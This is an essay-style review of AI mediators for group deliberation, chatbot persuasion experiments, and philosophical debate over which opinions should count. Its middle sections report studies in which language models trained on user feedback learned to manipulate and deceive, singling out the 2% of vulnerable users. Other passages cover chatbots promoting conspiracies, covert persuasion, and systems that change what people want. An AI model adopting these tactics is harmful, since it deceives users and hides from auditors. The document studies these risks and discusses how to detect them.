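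All participants first read a short neutral briefing. One group then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was instructed not to argue for either side. A second group considered the same questions alone and wrote down their thoughts. A third group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then joined a ten-minute text discussion with no AI.

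The experiment's main purpose was to measure the quality of discussion. A language model scored each message on qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had watched the video, and the benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. The same language model powered the chatbot and did the scoring, so the scores may have been biased towards the kind of reasoning the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of another model and with human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

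They also asked for opinions on a seven-point scale at three moments. The table shows the average size of people's changes, regardless of direction.

| Preparation | During preparation | Over the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written reflection | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

Talking to the chatbot made people reconsider sooner, but by the end all three groups had moved by about the same amount. The video group changed more during the discussion (0.70 points) than the chatbot group (0.55). The average direction of change did not differ between the three groups, which is some evidence that the chatbot did not steer people towards one side.

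The video group also shows how much opinions waver within a few minutes. After an unrelated video, 17.4% of people changed their rating of the policy, and 6.4% switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral. After talking to the chatbot, 30.1% changed their rating and 13.8% switched. More than half of the people who changed their rating after talking to the chatbot might therefore have done so anyway. Without a comparison group, a researcher could easily mistake this wavering for an effect of the AI.

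Opinions within groups converged during all the discussions. The distance between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points after chatbot reflection, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues suggest that talking to the chatbot prepares people to reach a deeper consensus. But they report only tests of whether each reduction differs from zero, so the differences between the three could be due to chance. The last survey came straight after the discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether opinions that people reconsidered privately last longer than those they changed in a group.

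### Looking for agreement or for missing views

Live AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in the larger of two experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), although participants preferred having it. In both experiments, groups of three discussed how to divide real money between charities. The larger one had 675 participants, who held some of their five-minute discussions with an AI facilitator and others without one.

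The facilitators did shift the share of money given to some charities, by up to 5.5 percentage points across the two experiments. Measuring only agreement would have missed this, since a group can agree just as much on a different decision. The facilitators may have added so little agreement partly because people already had an incentive to agree. Groups that reached more consensus had more say in how the researchers divided the money.

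*Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes Dynamic Deliberation, which combines live discussion with statements similar to the Habermas Machine's. Between rounds, an AI writes possible consensus statements for participants to vote on, then suggests what the next round should focus on to refine or extend the agreement. Participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the effects were strongest among people whose initial views were most extreme. This is encouraging, because such people might be expected to resist a search for consensus. But participants could have preferred the conversations without changing their minds, and the paper's summary gives no figures for how far opinions moved.

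Looking for common ground might also make a one-sided group more extreme. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared two AI facilitators in the Netherlands. The consensus-seeking version summarized what people had said, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. The diversity-seeking version used a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people to look for a type of person missing from the conversation, then presented arguments that such a person might make.

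Sixteen master's students in four groups tried both the consensus-seeking and diversity-seeking versions of the AI, discussing compulsory home energy improvements with one and offshore wind farms with the other. With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, most clearly a group in which three of the four members opposed the policy at the start. With the diversity-seeking AI, most groups became more moderate.

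The result makes sense if groups become more extreme because they hear an unbalanced set of arguments. When three people oppose a policy, a summary of their conversation mostly repeats arguments against it, while adding an absent supporter's arguments restores some balance. The same imbalance could also help explain why majorities tended to grow in the Habermas Machine experiments. However, four groups are far too few to establish this, and one unusual conversation could have produced much of the difference. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not conclusive. They had no groups without AI, so it is unclear whether the consensus-seeking version made the two groups more extreme or merely failed to stop them from becoming so.

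### Is convergence a success?

Critics of the Habermas Machine doubt that bringing opinions together is the right goal. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, a 2026 essay in Noema, Wichers objects that the system's designers built it to produce agreement and then used agreement as evidence that it worked. In her view, this settles in advance a question that democracy should leave open. She argues that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict, and that the losing side needs to be able to keep arguing.

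In *Computation and Deliberation*, a 2024 article in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that Tessler and colleagues' system could become a "consensus machine". He points out that they did not measure whether participants came to trust, respect or empathize with one another. Participants might have agreed on wording without dealing with what divided them. They might also examine a statement less critically if they believe a machine is neutral.

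Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement does not have to express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". Their 2026 paper adds that common ground can be a statement that the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another, which could set the agenda for a later discussion or vote.

Their own survey gives this reply some support. Participants said in 66.6% of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original text did, and they preferred their own text in 33.3%. They reported no change of view in 60.3% of cases, so in at least 27% they preferred the group statement without thinking that they had changed their minds. They may have felt that it expressed their existing opinion better, or valued its account of the other side.

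Wichers also conflates people's endorsement of the machine's statements with changes in their opinions. Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, not to change their opinions. They measured opinion change separately and could have found none, as they did among people who only read one another's views.

But the idea of settled disagreement justifies the statement, not the group agreement index. If a group can succeed by recording its disagreement accurately, a higher index is not a sign of success. Suppose all five members of Anna's group support compulsory voting until one explains what fines would mean for people on low incomes. Two members change their minds, and the index falls from 100 to 20. The group is more divided, but it may understand the issue better. Another group's index might rise from 20 to 100 because its two dissenters got tired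 of arguing.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a change of opinion as neither good nor bad in itself. They measured the quality of the discussion separately and also asked about empathy, one of the things Sætra found missing. People who had talked to the chatbot felt slightly more empathy for their opponents than people who had reflected in writing, and the difference was the same size before and after the discussion.

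In Tessler and colleagues' surveys, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, and they often reported learning about other people's views. This makes it less likely that the dissenters just gave in to pressure, although people are not always aware of what has influenced them.

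## Can a change of mind brought about by AI be told from manipulation?

People can be manipulated without feeling pressured, so participants' own reports can't settle whether an AI mediator changed their minds fairly. The question matters most when designers train the mediator to win approval, because it can then succeed either by writing a statement that suits people better or by changing what they want.

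Suppose a draft statement supports compulsory voting with a small fine, and the five members of Anna's group rate it from 0 to 10. The three supporters give it 8, 8 and 7, and the two opponents give it 3 and 2, for an average of 5.6. The mediator could raise the average to 7 in at least three ways.

| What the mediator does | Opponents' rating of the current draft | Group average | Opponents' rating of the first draft, asked again |
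|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a "none of the above" option to the draft | 6 and 6 | 7.0 | 3 and 2 |
| Keeps the draft and shows the opponents accurate evidence about turnout | 6 and 6 | 7.0 | 6 and 6 |
| Keeps the draft and tells the opponents about an invented election scandal | 6 and 6 | 7.0 | 6 and 6 |

The approval score is the same whether the mediator changed the text, informed the opponents or deceived them, so training on it favours none of the three. Asking the opponents to rate the first draft again would show whether the text or their views had changed, but not whether the mediator had informed or deceived them.

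The Habermas Machine predicts how people will rank its drafts from what they have already written, so changing their opinions gives it no advantage at this stage. But its designers trained it on how people judged earlier drafts after reading them. If some of those drafts were rated highly because they persuaded their readers, the machine may have learned to write more like them.

### When a system can change what people want

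Most methods for making AI act on people's preferences represent those preferences as a single, fixed reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule change. In their model, the AI takes an action aₜ at each step t. The action affects the state of the world, sₜ, and also the person's "cognitive state", θₜ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Different cognitive states can give the same action different scores, so designers have to decide whose scores count. One option is to add up the scores the person gives at the time:

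U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

In one example, the AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the theories at first, so he rates the first showing −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later showing +100. Over three steps the AI's total score is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which makes influencing Bob its best policy. Under Bob's original preferences, the total would be −300.

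These scores don't prove that the system manipulated Bob. Suppose it had offered him piano lessons, and he hated the first one and loved the rest. The scores would be the same, but most people would think the system had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the same influence look desirable.

One paper defines a system as influencing someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. It compares eight goals that designers could give a system and finds a flaw in each.

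| What the system tries to maximize | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's satisfaction at each moment | It can gain by making her easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Her verdict at the end | It can gain by changing the judge |
| Satisfaction by her initial standards | It may keep her from changing her mind, or make her later self miserable |
| Satisfaction by the standards she would have developed without the AI | It gets no credit for helping her improve on those standards |
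| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her preferences develop | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| Satisfaction by one set of standards that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the standards |
| Improvements that every possible version of her prefers to inaction | There may not be any |

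The misery in the third row comes from an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, someone called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues propose the cautious rule in the last row. It would let a mediator correct a misleading phrase if Anna would want the correction whatever she came to think of compulsory voting. But it would rule out most useful discussion, because the mediator could not show her new evidence if any version of her would rather it had done nothing.

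Limiting how far ahead the system plans only partly protects against manipulation. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if changing a person raises the scores she gives on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her. A platform that people use for years therefore carries a risk that a one-hour session may not. But a system that plans only a short way ahead may still use clickbait, which works immediately, and it won't account for users' later loss of trust.

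In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users might respond differently, but the results show that training on user feedback can produce a manipulative model without anyone intending it.

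Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to using inaction as the baseline. Doing nothing always passes the cautious rule, so following it will often mean doing nothing, even for someone whose preferences are already developing badly, as in addiction. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being as long as it does not make factual errors worse, she still endorses what happened when she looks back, and her preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a chosen comparison. For a teaching system, the comparison might be a human tutor.

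Suppose Anna would have rated compulsory voting at 8 in each of three weeks with a human mediator, but rates it at 7, 6 and 5 with an AI. The differences of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6. If the designers had set a limit of 4, the AI would have influenced her too much. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limit should be. The limit also applies equally to an excellent argument and an effective lie, and only the separate rule about factual errors distinguishes them.

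### How strongly chatbots can persuade

In *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had thought such beliefs nearly immune to evidence. The result was encouraging, but it did not show whether the chatbot persuaded people because it was right.

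Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, the researchers told a model without its usual safeguards to argue for or against the theory. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger and the chatbot as more informative than those who heard the case against it. A standard model with its safeguards gave similar results, though one later model mostly refused to promote the conspiracies.

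The largest experiments on political persuasion suggest that AI models persuade mainly through the amount of information they supply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Telling models to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points, more than telling them to use stories or moral appeals did. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average.

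As the models became more persuasive, they became less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and people who started out opposed by 26.5, while getting nearly 30% of its claims wrong. The errors may have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

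*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points to the same cause. The AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. When limited to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. A group statement based on five short opinions contains few checkable claims, so a mediator that only drafts statements is probably much less persuasive than one that chats with each member.

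These experiments paid people to have a political conversation, so they may exaggerate how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant to use for several months. For some, the assistant secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, these voters' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

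This is partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the people in the secret-persuasion group never encountered it. Even those who did changed their views far less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. This is reassuring about everyday chatbots but less so about deliberation tools, because people come to a deliberation to discuss one political question at length, and chatbots persuade best in that kind of conversation.

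A mediator could also win people's signatures without changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to get people to sign real British petitions, with sizable effects. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that research found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated. Endorsing a group statement is also a small political act, so a high endorsement rate is weak evidence that people have come to believe it.

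Chatbots can change opinions without arguing for a side. *Beyond argumentation*, another working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants. A "Socratic" chatbot asked some of them to spell out the arguments for their position. Among people with extreme views on gun regulation related to mental health, those who used this chatbot became more moderate than those who reflected in writing or used an AI that only corrected their grammar. In the second experiment, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, chatbot users with extreme views also gave more money to the other side's causes.

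The transcripts suggest that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives, and that their arguments did not improve. A month later, only part of the change remained. Participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups, which the paper takes as a sign of autonomy. That inference is weak, because people who had been skilfully manipulated would also feel in control. The effects were largest among people with little confidence in their views and those most easily swayed by political leaders, so the chatbot may have most influenced open-minded people, suggestible people or both.

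### DeliberationBench

Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose in *DeliberationBench* to judge a chatbot's influence by comparing it with that of a deliberative poll, in which people spend a weekend receiving balanced information and discussing it. If talking to the chatbot changes people's minds in the same direction as the poll does, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is benign. People who disagree about tax could accept this standard, because they need to agree only that the poll was fair.

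The test uses 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They cover taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers assigned 4,088 Americans at random to one of 12 topics and one of six widely used models. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, which was told to act as a discussion partner and not to persuade. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

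About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This correlation was statistically significant for the questions on both American politics (p = 0.02) and AI (p = 0.01). The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot or answering the questions twice does not explain it. The six models had very similar effects, although people liked some much more than others.

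Deliberation in the polls had also reduced the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of how widely they are spread, by 0.13 points. It rose after the chatbot conversations, by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on those about AI. The increase was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07), so some of it may have had nothing to do with the discussion. The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same.

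Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, though the study did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that people talking privately with a chatbot don't have to face a real opponent. Either way, a tool based on separate conversations might nudge the average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll without bringing people closer together.

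Two sets of effects can be strongly correlated even when their sizes differ greatly. Suppose a poll raises support for three proposals by 2, 1 and 0 points, and a chatbot raises it by 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The correlation is perfect, although the chatbot's effect is only a fifth as large. Averages also don't show why each person changed their mind. One participant might have learned how ranked-choice voting works, while another gave in to flattery.

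### Is a deliberative poll a fair standard?

The strongest reason to use deliberative polls is that their safeguards are known and can be inspected. But someone still has to choose what goes into the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that no such choice is free of bias. The standard also comes from a Western liberal tradition, and the data Hewitt and colleagues use are all American.

Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. For a question nobody has deliberated on, there is no standard to compare against, so the method can't check a mediator on the new and local issues where a government might most want to use one. It could show whether a model is generally trustworthy on old questions, but a government would have to hope that the model behaves the same way on new ones.

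A chatbot may also be right where a poll was wrong. If Anna learns from her chatbot about a recent study showing that fines for non-voters fall mainly on the poor, she may have a good reason to move away from the poll's result. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend examining large differences from poll results one at a time, and being especially suspicious when they benefit the company that makes the model.

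They also warn developers against using the benchmark as a training target, because a model could match the polls' results by very different means. The warning seems right. A model rewarded whenever users moved towards the result of an earlier poll would learn to push them there with whatever worked, including flattery and misleading facts. Its high score would then no longer indicate whether its influence was fair.

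### Four tests of legitimate influence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common distinction between rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people genuinely endorse their new beliefs, and manipulation, which works without their full awareness or understanding. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The word "deliberately" is a problem because the models that Williams and Carroll trained learned to manipulate without anyone intending it.

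*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) looks for outward signs of manipulation instead, such as a concealed aim, the use of a person's weaknesses, and messages targeted at that person. It treats whose interests the influence serves as a separate question. A mediator that exploited Anna's fear of conflict to get her to sign a sensible compromise would be manipulating her for the group's benefit.

The first requirement is that the AI tell the truth. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that deception always bypasses rational decision-making. But an AI can also mislead with true statements. When Costello and colleagues told a model to use only accurate arguments, the share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, yet it still raised belief in the conspiracies by 4.6 points. About nine in ten of those conspiracy theories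 were false. The model selected suggestive facts and left out the context. A mediator could do the same to Anna by describing three real pensioners who were fined for not voting, but not mentioning that most non-voters had their fines waived.

Another test is whether the person can give reasons for her new opinion. This would catch an opinion that rests only on mood or repetition, but not one produced by a flood of dubious facts, which leaves people with plenty of reasons. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The test can also reject legitimate changes. A voter who has listened to an immigrant's story may understand something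 new, yet struggle to state it as an argument.

Giving both sides equal room would have prevented the one-sided story about the pensioners. It works best when the disagreement is about values. When the evidence strongly favors one side, equal room misleads people by suggesting that the question is open. A chatbot that spent five minutes arguing for the existence of chemtrails, the supposed spraying of the public from aircraft, and five arguing against it would give both sides equal room but leave some listeners worse informed. Equal length also doesn't guarantee balance, because a mediator can pair one side's best argument with the other side's worst.

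The remaining test is whether the person endorses the change afterwards. Bob passes it because, as a conspiracy theorist, he is glad that the system showed him conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary case in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Soothing her worries about her health is easier than changing her diet, so the assistant does that, and she ends up contentedly eating fast food. A person's later endorsement may therefore show only that the influence was thorough. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) goes further and describes a hypothetical AI that changes people's views of what counts as manipulation, so that they approve of being deceived. Whether later opinions deserve more authority than earlier ones is a question that also arises without AI.

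A stricter version of this test would check whether the new opinion persists once the person learns what the AI got wrong. Costello and colleagues came close to running it. After the conversations promoting conspiracies, a second chatbot told people that the first had misled them and corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the last experiment, the researchers also corrected false claims made against conspiracies, and the change of mind persisted. The correction therefore distinguished well-founded changes from badly founded ones, at least on average. This test would be harder to use on compulsory voting, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the law, and because someone has to decide what a complete account would include.

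Manipulation may be easier to detect in what an AI writes than in what people come to believe. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors could look for political slant by repeatedly sending the chatbot the same questions. Auditors could test an AI mediator by giving it two sets of opinions that differ only in which side is the majority, then checking whether it treats the minority equally well in both. But audits would have to cover a wide range of users. If a system manipulates only the 2% of users who are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve those users.

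## Which opinions should count: those before, just after or long after deliberation?

Suppose that this time Anna says in a survey in May that she opposes compulsory voting. In June she attends a deliberative poll, and after a weekend of briefings and discussion she supports it. When researchers contact her the following March, she opposes it again.

Most of the shift in opinion in Dallas had also faded ten months later, so a government that consults people in this way should expect many of them to change their minds and then drift back, as Anna did. It would then have three sincere answers from each of them. Asking a fourth time would not help much, because the difficulty is deciding what makes an opinion worth counting.

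### What people want now

The simplest rule is to count the opinion a person holds at the moment of decision, as elections do. A referendum in May or March would record Anna as an opponent, and one at the end of June as a supporter. The argument for this rule is that it respects people as adults who can work out for themselves what they want. A government that sets aside Anna's answer in March because it prefers the one she gave in June treats her as someone who doesn't know her own mind.

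People who object to this often call it paternalism, which means overriding someone's wishes for her own good. It would be paternalistic for officials to confiscate Anna's cigarettes because she had once wanted to quit. The charge fits less well here, because compulsory voting applies to everyone, and officials who prefer her June answer may have reasons other than her good. The social theorist Elster (1986) stresses this difference in *The Market and the Forum*. He argues that shoppers may have whatever they like to the extent that their choices affect only themselves, but citizens express preferences about situations that also affect other people, who may legitimately object if those preferences are defective.

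Part of the complaint holds even if Elster is right. If officials accept Ben's current opinion but replace Anna's with one she held earlier, they deny her an equal say, whatever their motive.

The rule's main weakness is that the result depends on when the vote is held. If enough people changed their minds when Anna did, the law would fail in May, pass in June and fail again in March, so whoever set the date could decide the outcome.

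Some economists would respect Anna by looking at her opportunities rather than choosing between her answers. Fumagalli (2024), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, describes the view, defended by Robert Sugden and others, that opportunities are valuable whether or not people's choices reveal consistent and stable preferences. Under Sugden's "opportunity criterion", as Thoma (2020) explains, a person's welfare rises whenever she keeps all her options and gains more. The criterion works better for shops than for laws. Voluntary voting lets Anna vote or stay at home free of charge, and a fine means she can no longer stay at home for free. Applied to her own choices alone, the criterion therefore counts against fines in all three months, whatever her opinion of them.

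### How the opinion came about

Elster thinks that the origin of a preference can disqualify it. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He dislikes them only because he can't have them, so his dislike is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Someone who takes preferences as given would miss this and conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster calls a preference like the fox's adaptive. He also describes people who want something because it is out of reach, and would stop wanting it if they got it.

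Anna's opposition in May could be adaptive. Suppose she rents her flat and has concluded that politicians will never listen to renters. She may have made this easier to bear by deciding that elections are a waste of time, so a law requiring her to vote seems pointless to her. Her opposition would then result from the situation that the law's supporters hope to change.

Besides adaptation, the causes Elster considers irrelevant include conformity, the urge to be different, an obsession with novelty and an unreasonable resistance to it. Any of these could have affected any of Anna's answers. In June she may have followed the majority of her small group, and by March she may have conformed to her friends' views again. Elster admits that he cannot give a positive definition of an autonomous preference, and he calls one of his own attempts "a singularly unhelpful explanation". Officials who adopted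 his test would know which causes to look for, but they couldn't directly observe which ones had influenced an answer.

Elster thinks discussion might improve people's preferences, but he doesn't assume that it removes these causes. People can't openly defend a policy just because it benefits them, so they have to argue from the common good, and may come to care about it if they keep doing so. However, groups can reinforce their members' errors, and people can sincerely hold whichever theory of the common good favours them. Discussion also usually has to stop before everyone agrees, so it can add to voting but never replace it.

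He would even trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it were unanimous, because unanimity may mean that people followed the majority. Each of them might have dissented if one other person had done so first. On this view, if a mediator wins over all five members of a group, they have reason to check how it happened.

Elster's approach therefore favours Anna's June answer only if the event protected her from pressure. The mixed groups and private questionnaires of a deliberative poll offer some protection.

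Cass Sunstein reached similar conclusions in a 1991 article, "Preferences and Politics", which argues that a democratic government may sometimes depart from people's existing preferences. He had three situations in mind:

- Citizens may judge that society should have something they seldom choose for themselves. People who mostly watch comedies may still vote to fund serious broadcasting.
- Preferences may have adapted to unjust conditions or to a lack of opportunities.
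- A series of choices that each seem attractive at the time may harm the person over a lifetime, as in addiction.

According to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, accepting these exceptions commits Sunstein to a different theory of democracy from the economic one, in which only the preferences people hold in private justify public action.

Sunstein's comparison with broadcasting explains how Anna could support compulsory voting in June even if she seldom votes. She may want a country where everyone votes and know that she won't vote without a push. His point about injustice would justify discounting her May answer if it resulted from years of neglect by politicians. But returning to an old opinion does not by itself put someone in any of the three situations. If nothing unjust produced Anna's March answer, Sunstein's argument gives the government no reason to ignore it.

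A government could also try to clean up a preference before rejecting it. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin 1995, first published in 1986) begins with a problem for utilitarianism. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, a sadist's pleasure in hurting someone counts in the same way as a starving person's relief at getting a meal. Many philosophers respond by turning to rights, which protect people from the preferences of others. Goodin thinks this is premature, because there is more to a preference than its place in a ranking. Elster describes Goodin's proposal as a kind of self-censorship, in which people filter their own preferences.

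To apply this to Anna, the government would need to know her reasons for each answer. If she opposes the law in March because fines would hurt people on low incomes, her opposition should count in full. If she opposes it because she would rather young people stayed at home, the government could ask what she would think with that reason set aside. This is easier to do with an AI mediator that collects written opinions than with a yes-or-no survey. The method is also easier to abuse with a mediator, because somebody has to decide which reasons are dirty.

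*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* describes the general problem. The stricter the conditions a desire must meet before it counts, the more freely a government can override what people actually want. Sunstein and the economist Amartya Sen respond by relying on democratic deliberation to deal with adaptive preferences. Unlike correction by officials, deliberation let Anna revise her own opinion in June, after hearing both sides, so nobody had to guess what she would say if she were better informed.

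### Advice while the arguments are fresh

Fishkin and his colleagues give the clearest argument for counting opinions just after deliberation in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*. For them, the purpose of consulting a random sample is to learn what the public thinks when the issues are fresh and people have really engaged with the competing arguments. They treat the group's judgment at that point as a recommendation about what should be done. They expect opinions to revert, wholly or partly, as people forget, return to their usual friends and media, and hear news that may give only one side, but they don't think this undermines the recommendation.

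Juries work in a similar way. A juror may vote to convict after two weeks of evidence, then have doubts a year later, when she has forgotten most of the evidence and her friends keep questioning her decision. The verdict stands because she reached it when she knew the case best. But if her doubts come from a new witness, the court may have to reconsider the case. So it matters why opinions change, and a survey that shows only that they reverted does not reveal the reason.

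| Why Anna changed back | Answer this favours | What researchers could look for |
|---|---|---|
| She forgot the arguments | June | Her support returns when she rereads the briefing |
| Her friends and family disapprove of the law | June, if she felt freer there | She supports the law when she is sure nobody at home will find out |
| The mood of the weekend wore off | May and March | Rereading the briefing makes no difference |
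| She learned something new | March | She can say what she learned, and it is true |
| She has been wavering all along | None of them by itself | Her answers keep changing when they ask every few weeks |

Fishkin and his colleagues group several of these causes together. Fading memory supports their argument. News supports it less clearly, because they say it can offer added perspectives as well as one-sided ones, and someone who has heard all the June arguments plus a good new one is better informed than she was in June. Social pressure can affect people during deliberation as well as afterwards. Anna's friends may have worn her down, but the dozen likeable strangers she had spent three days with may have swayed her too.

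The most damaging explanation would be that the occasion itself changed people's opinions temporarily. People who have travelled to a hotel, met experts and heard that their opinions matter may be unusually generous, or unusually willing to try out a new idea. In Dallas, participants' warmer feelings towards the other party faded along with most of the changes in their policy opinions. A passing mood would explain this, although forgetting could too.

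Wavering alone may explain why one person's answers change. Suppose Anna has a 75% chance of opposing the law whenever someone asks her. The probability that she answers "against", "for" and "against" is then 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 14%. Officials would be wrong to read much into her three answers. But wavering can't explain the average shift in Dallas, because the control group should have wavered too and its average opinions hardly moved.

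Fishkin's argument succeeds when deliberation is used for advice. A government that wants to know how people judge a proposal after studying it should use the June answers, even if it expects them to fade. But this does not show that people who disagree in March are mistaken. Ministers who act on the recommendation will still have to defend the law to Anna in March, because she has a vote.

### People who stayed at home

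The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Even if deliberation improves participants' opinions, most citizens have not taken part. If a small group decides policy, everyone else has to defer to people who thought about the subject on their behalf. Lafont calls this blind deference, and regards it as a shortcut that bypasses the public instead of persuading it.

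The random sample may not fully answer her, because it resembles the country most closely in May, before the weekend changes participants' opinions. The weekend is valuable because it changes them, but the more it does so, the less they match everyone else's. Suppose 40 of 100 participants support compulsory voting beforehand and 60 do afterwards. Ben, who stayed at home, opposes it. Supporters of the poll may tell him that he would have changed his mind if he had gone. He might have, but 40 participants still oppose compulsory voting after the weekend, and he can't know which group he would have joined.

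One reply is that citizens defer to other people all the time. Few of them read the bills their representatives vote on, and hardly anyone sits through a trial before accepting the verdict. But voters can remove their representatives, which they can't do with a random sample, and juries don't normally make laws that bind the whole country.

A better reply is that deference need not be blind. In Oregon, panels of citizens have studied ballot measures and written a short statement of their findings, with arguments for and against, for the official pamphlet sent to voters. Ben could read such a statement and decide how much to trust it. If the panel said that fines fall mainly on poor people, he could check. Lafont could accept this use, because she objects to letting deliberative groups replace the public's own judgment, not to the groups themselves. She wants them to start a wider debate or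 challenge a settled majority.

The remaining reply is to let many more people deliberate. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* presents its findings as a reason to scale up deliberation. It cites a 2004 scenario by Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin in which the whole country deliberates shortly before a national election. Nobody would have to defer to a sample, and the vote would come before opinions had time to revert. Automated moderators make this cheaper than it was in 2004. But people would still have to give up their time, and Elster warns that those willing to do so come disproportionately from privileged groups.

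By March, Anna, like Ben, has to live with a recommendation she disagrees with, but she once understood the reasons for it and helped to make it. Lafont's objection is therefore much weaker for her than for Ben. But it still means that the government should publish the June result and argue for it, rather than make it law solely on the recommendation of 60 people.

### No final, fully informed opinion

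Defenders of considered opinions often suggest that what Anna really wants is what she would want if she knew everything relevant, and that the weekend in June took her part of the way there. The philosopher David Sobel argued in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that there is no fully informed standpoint to approach.

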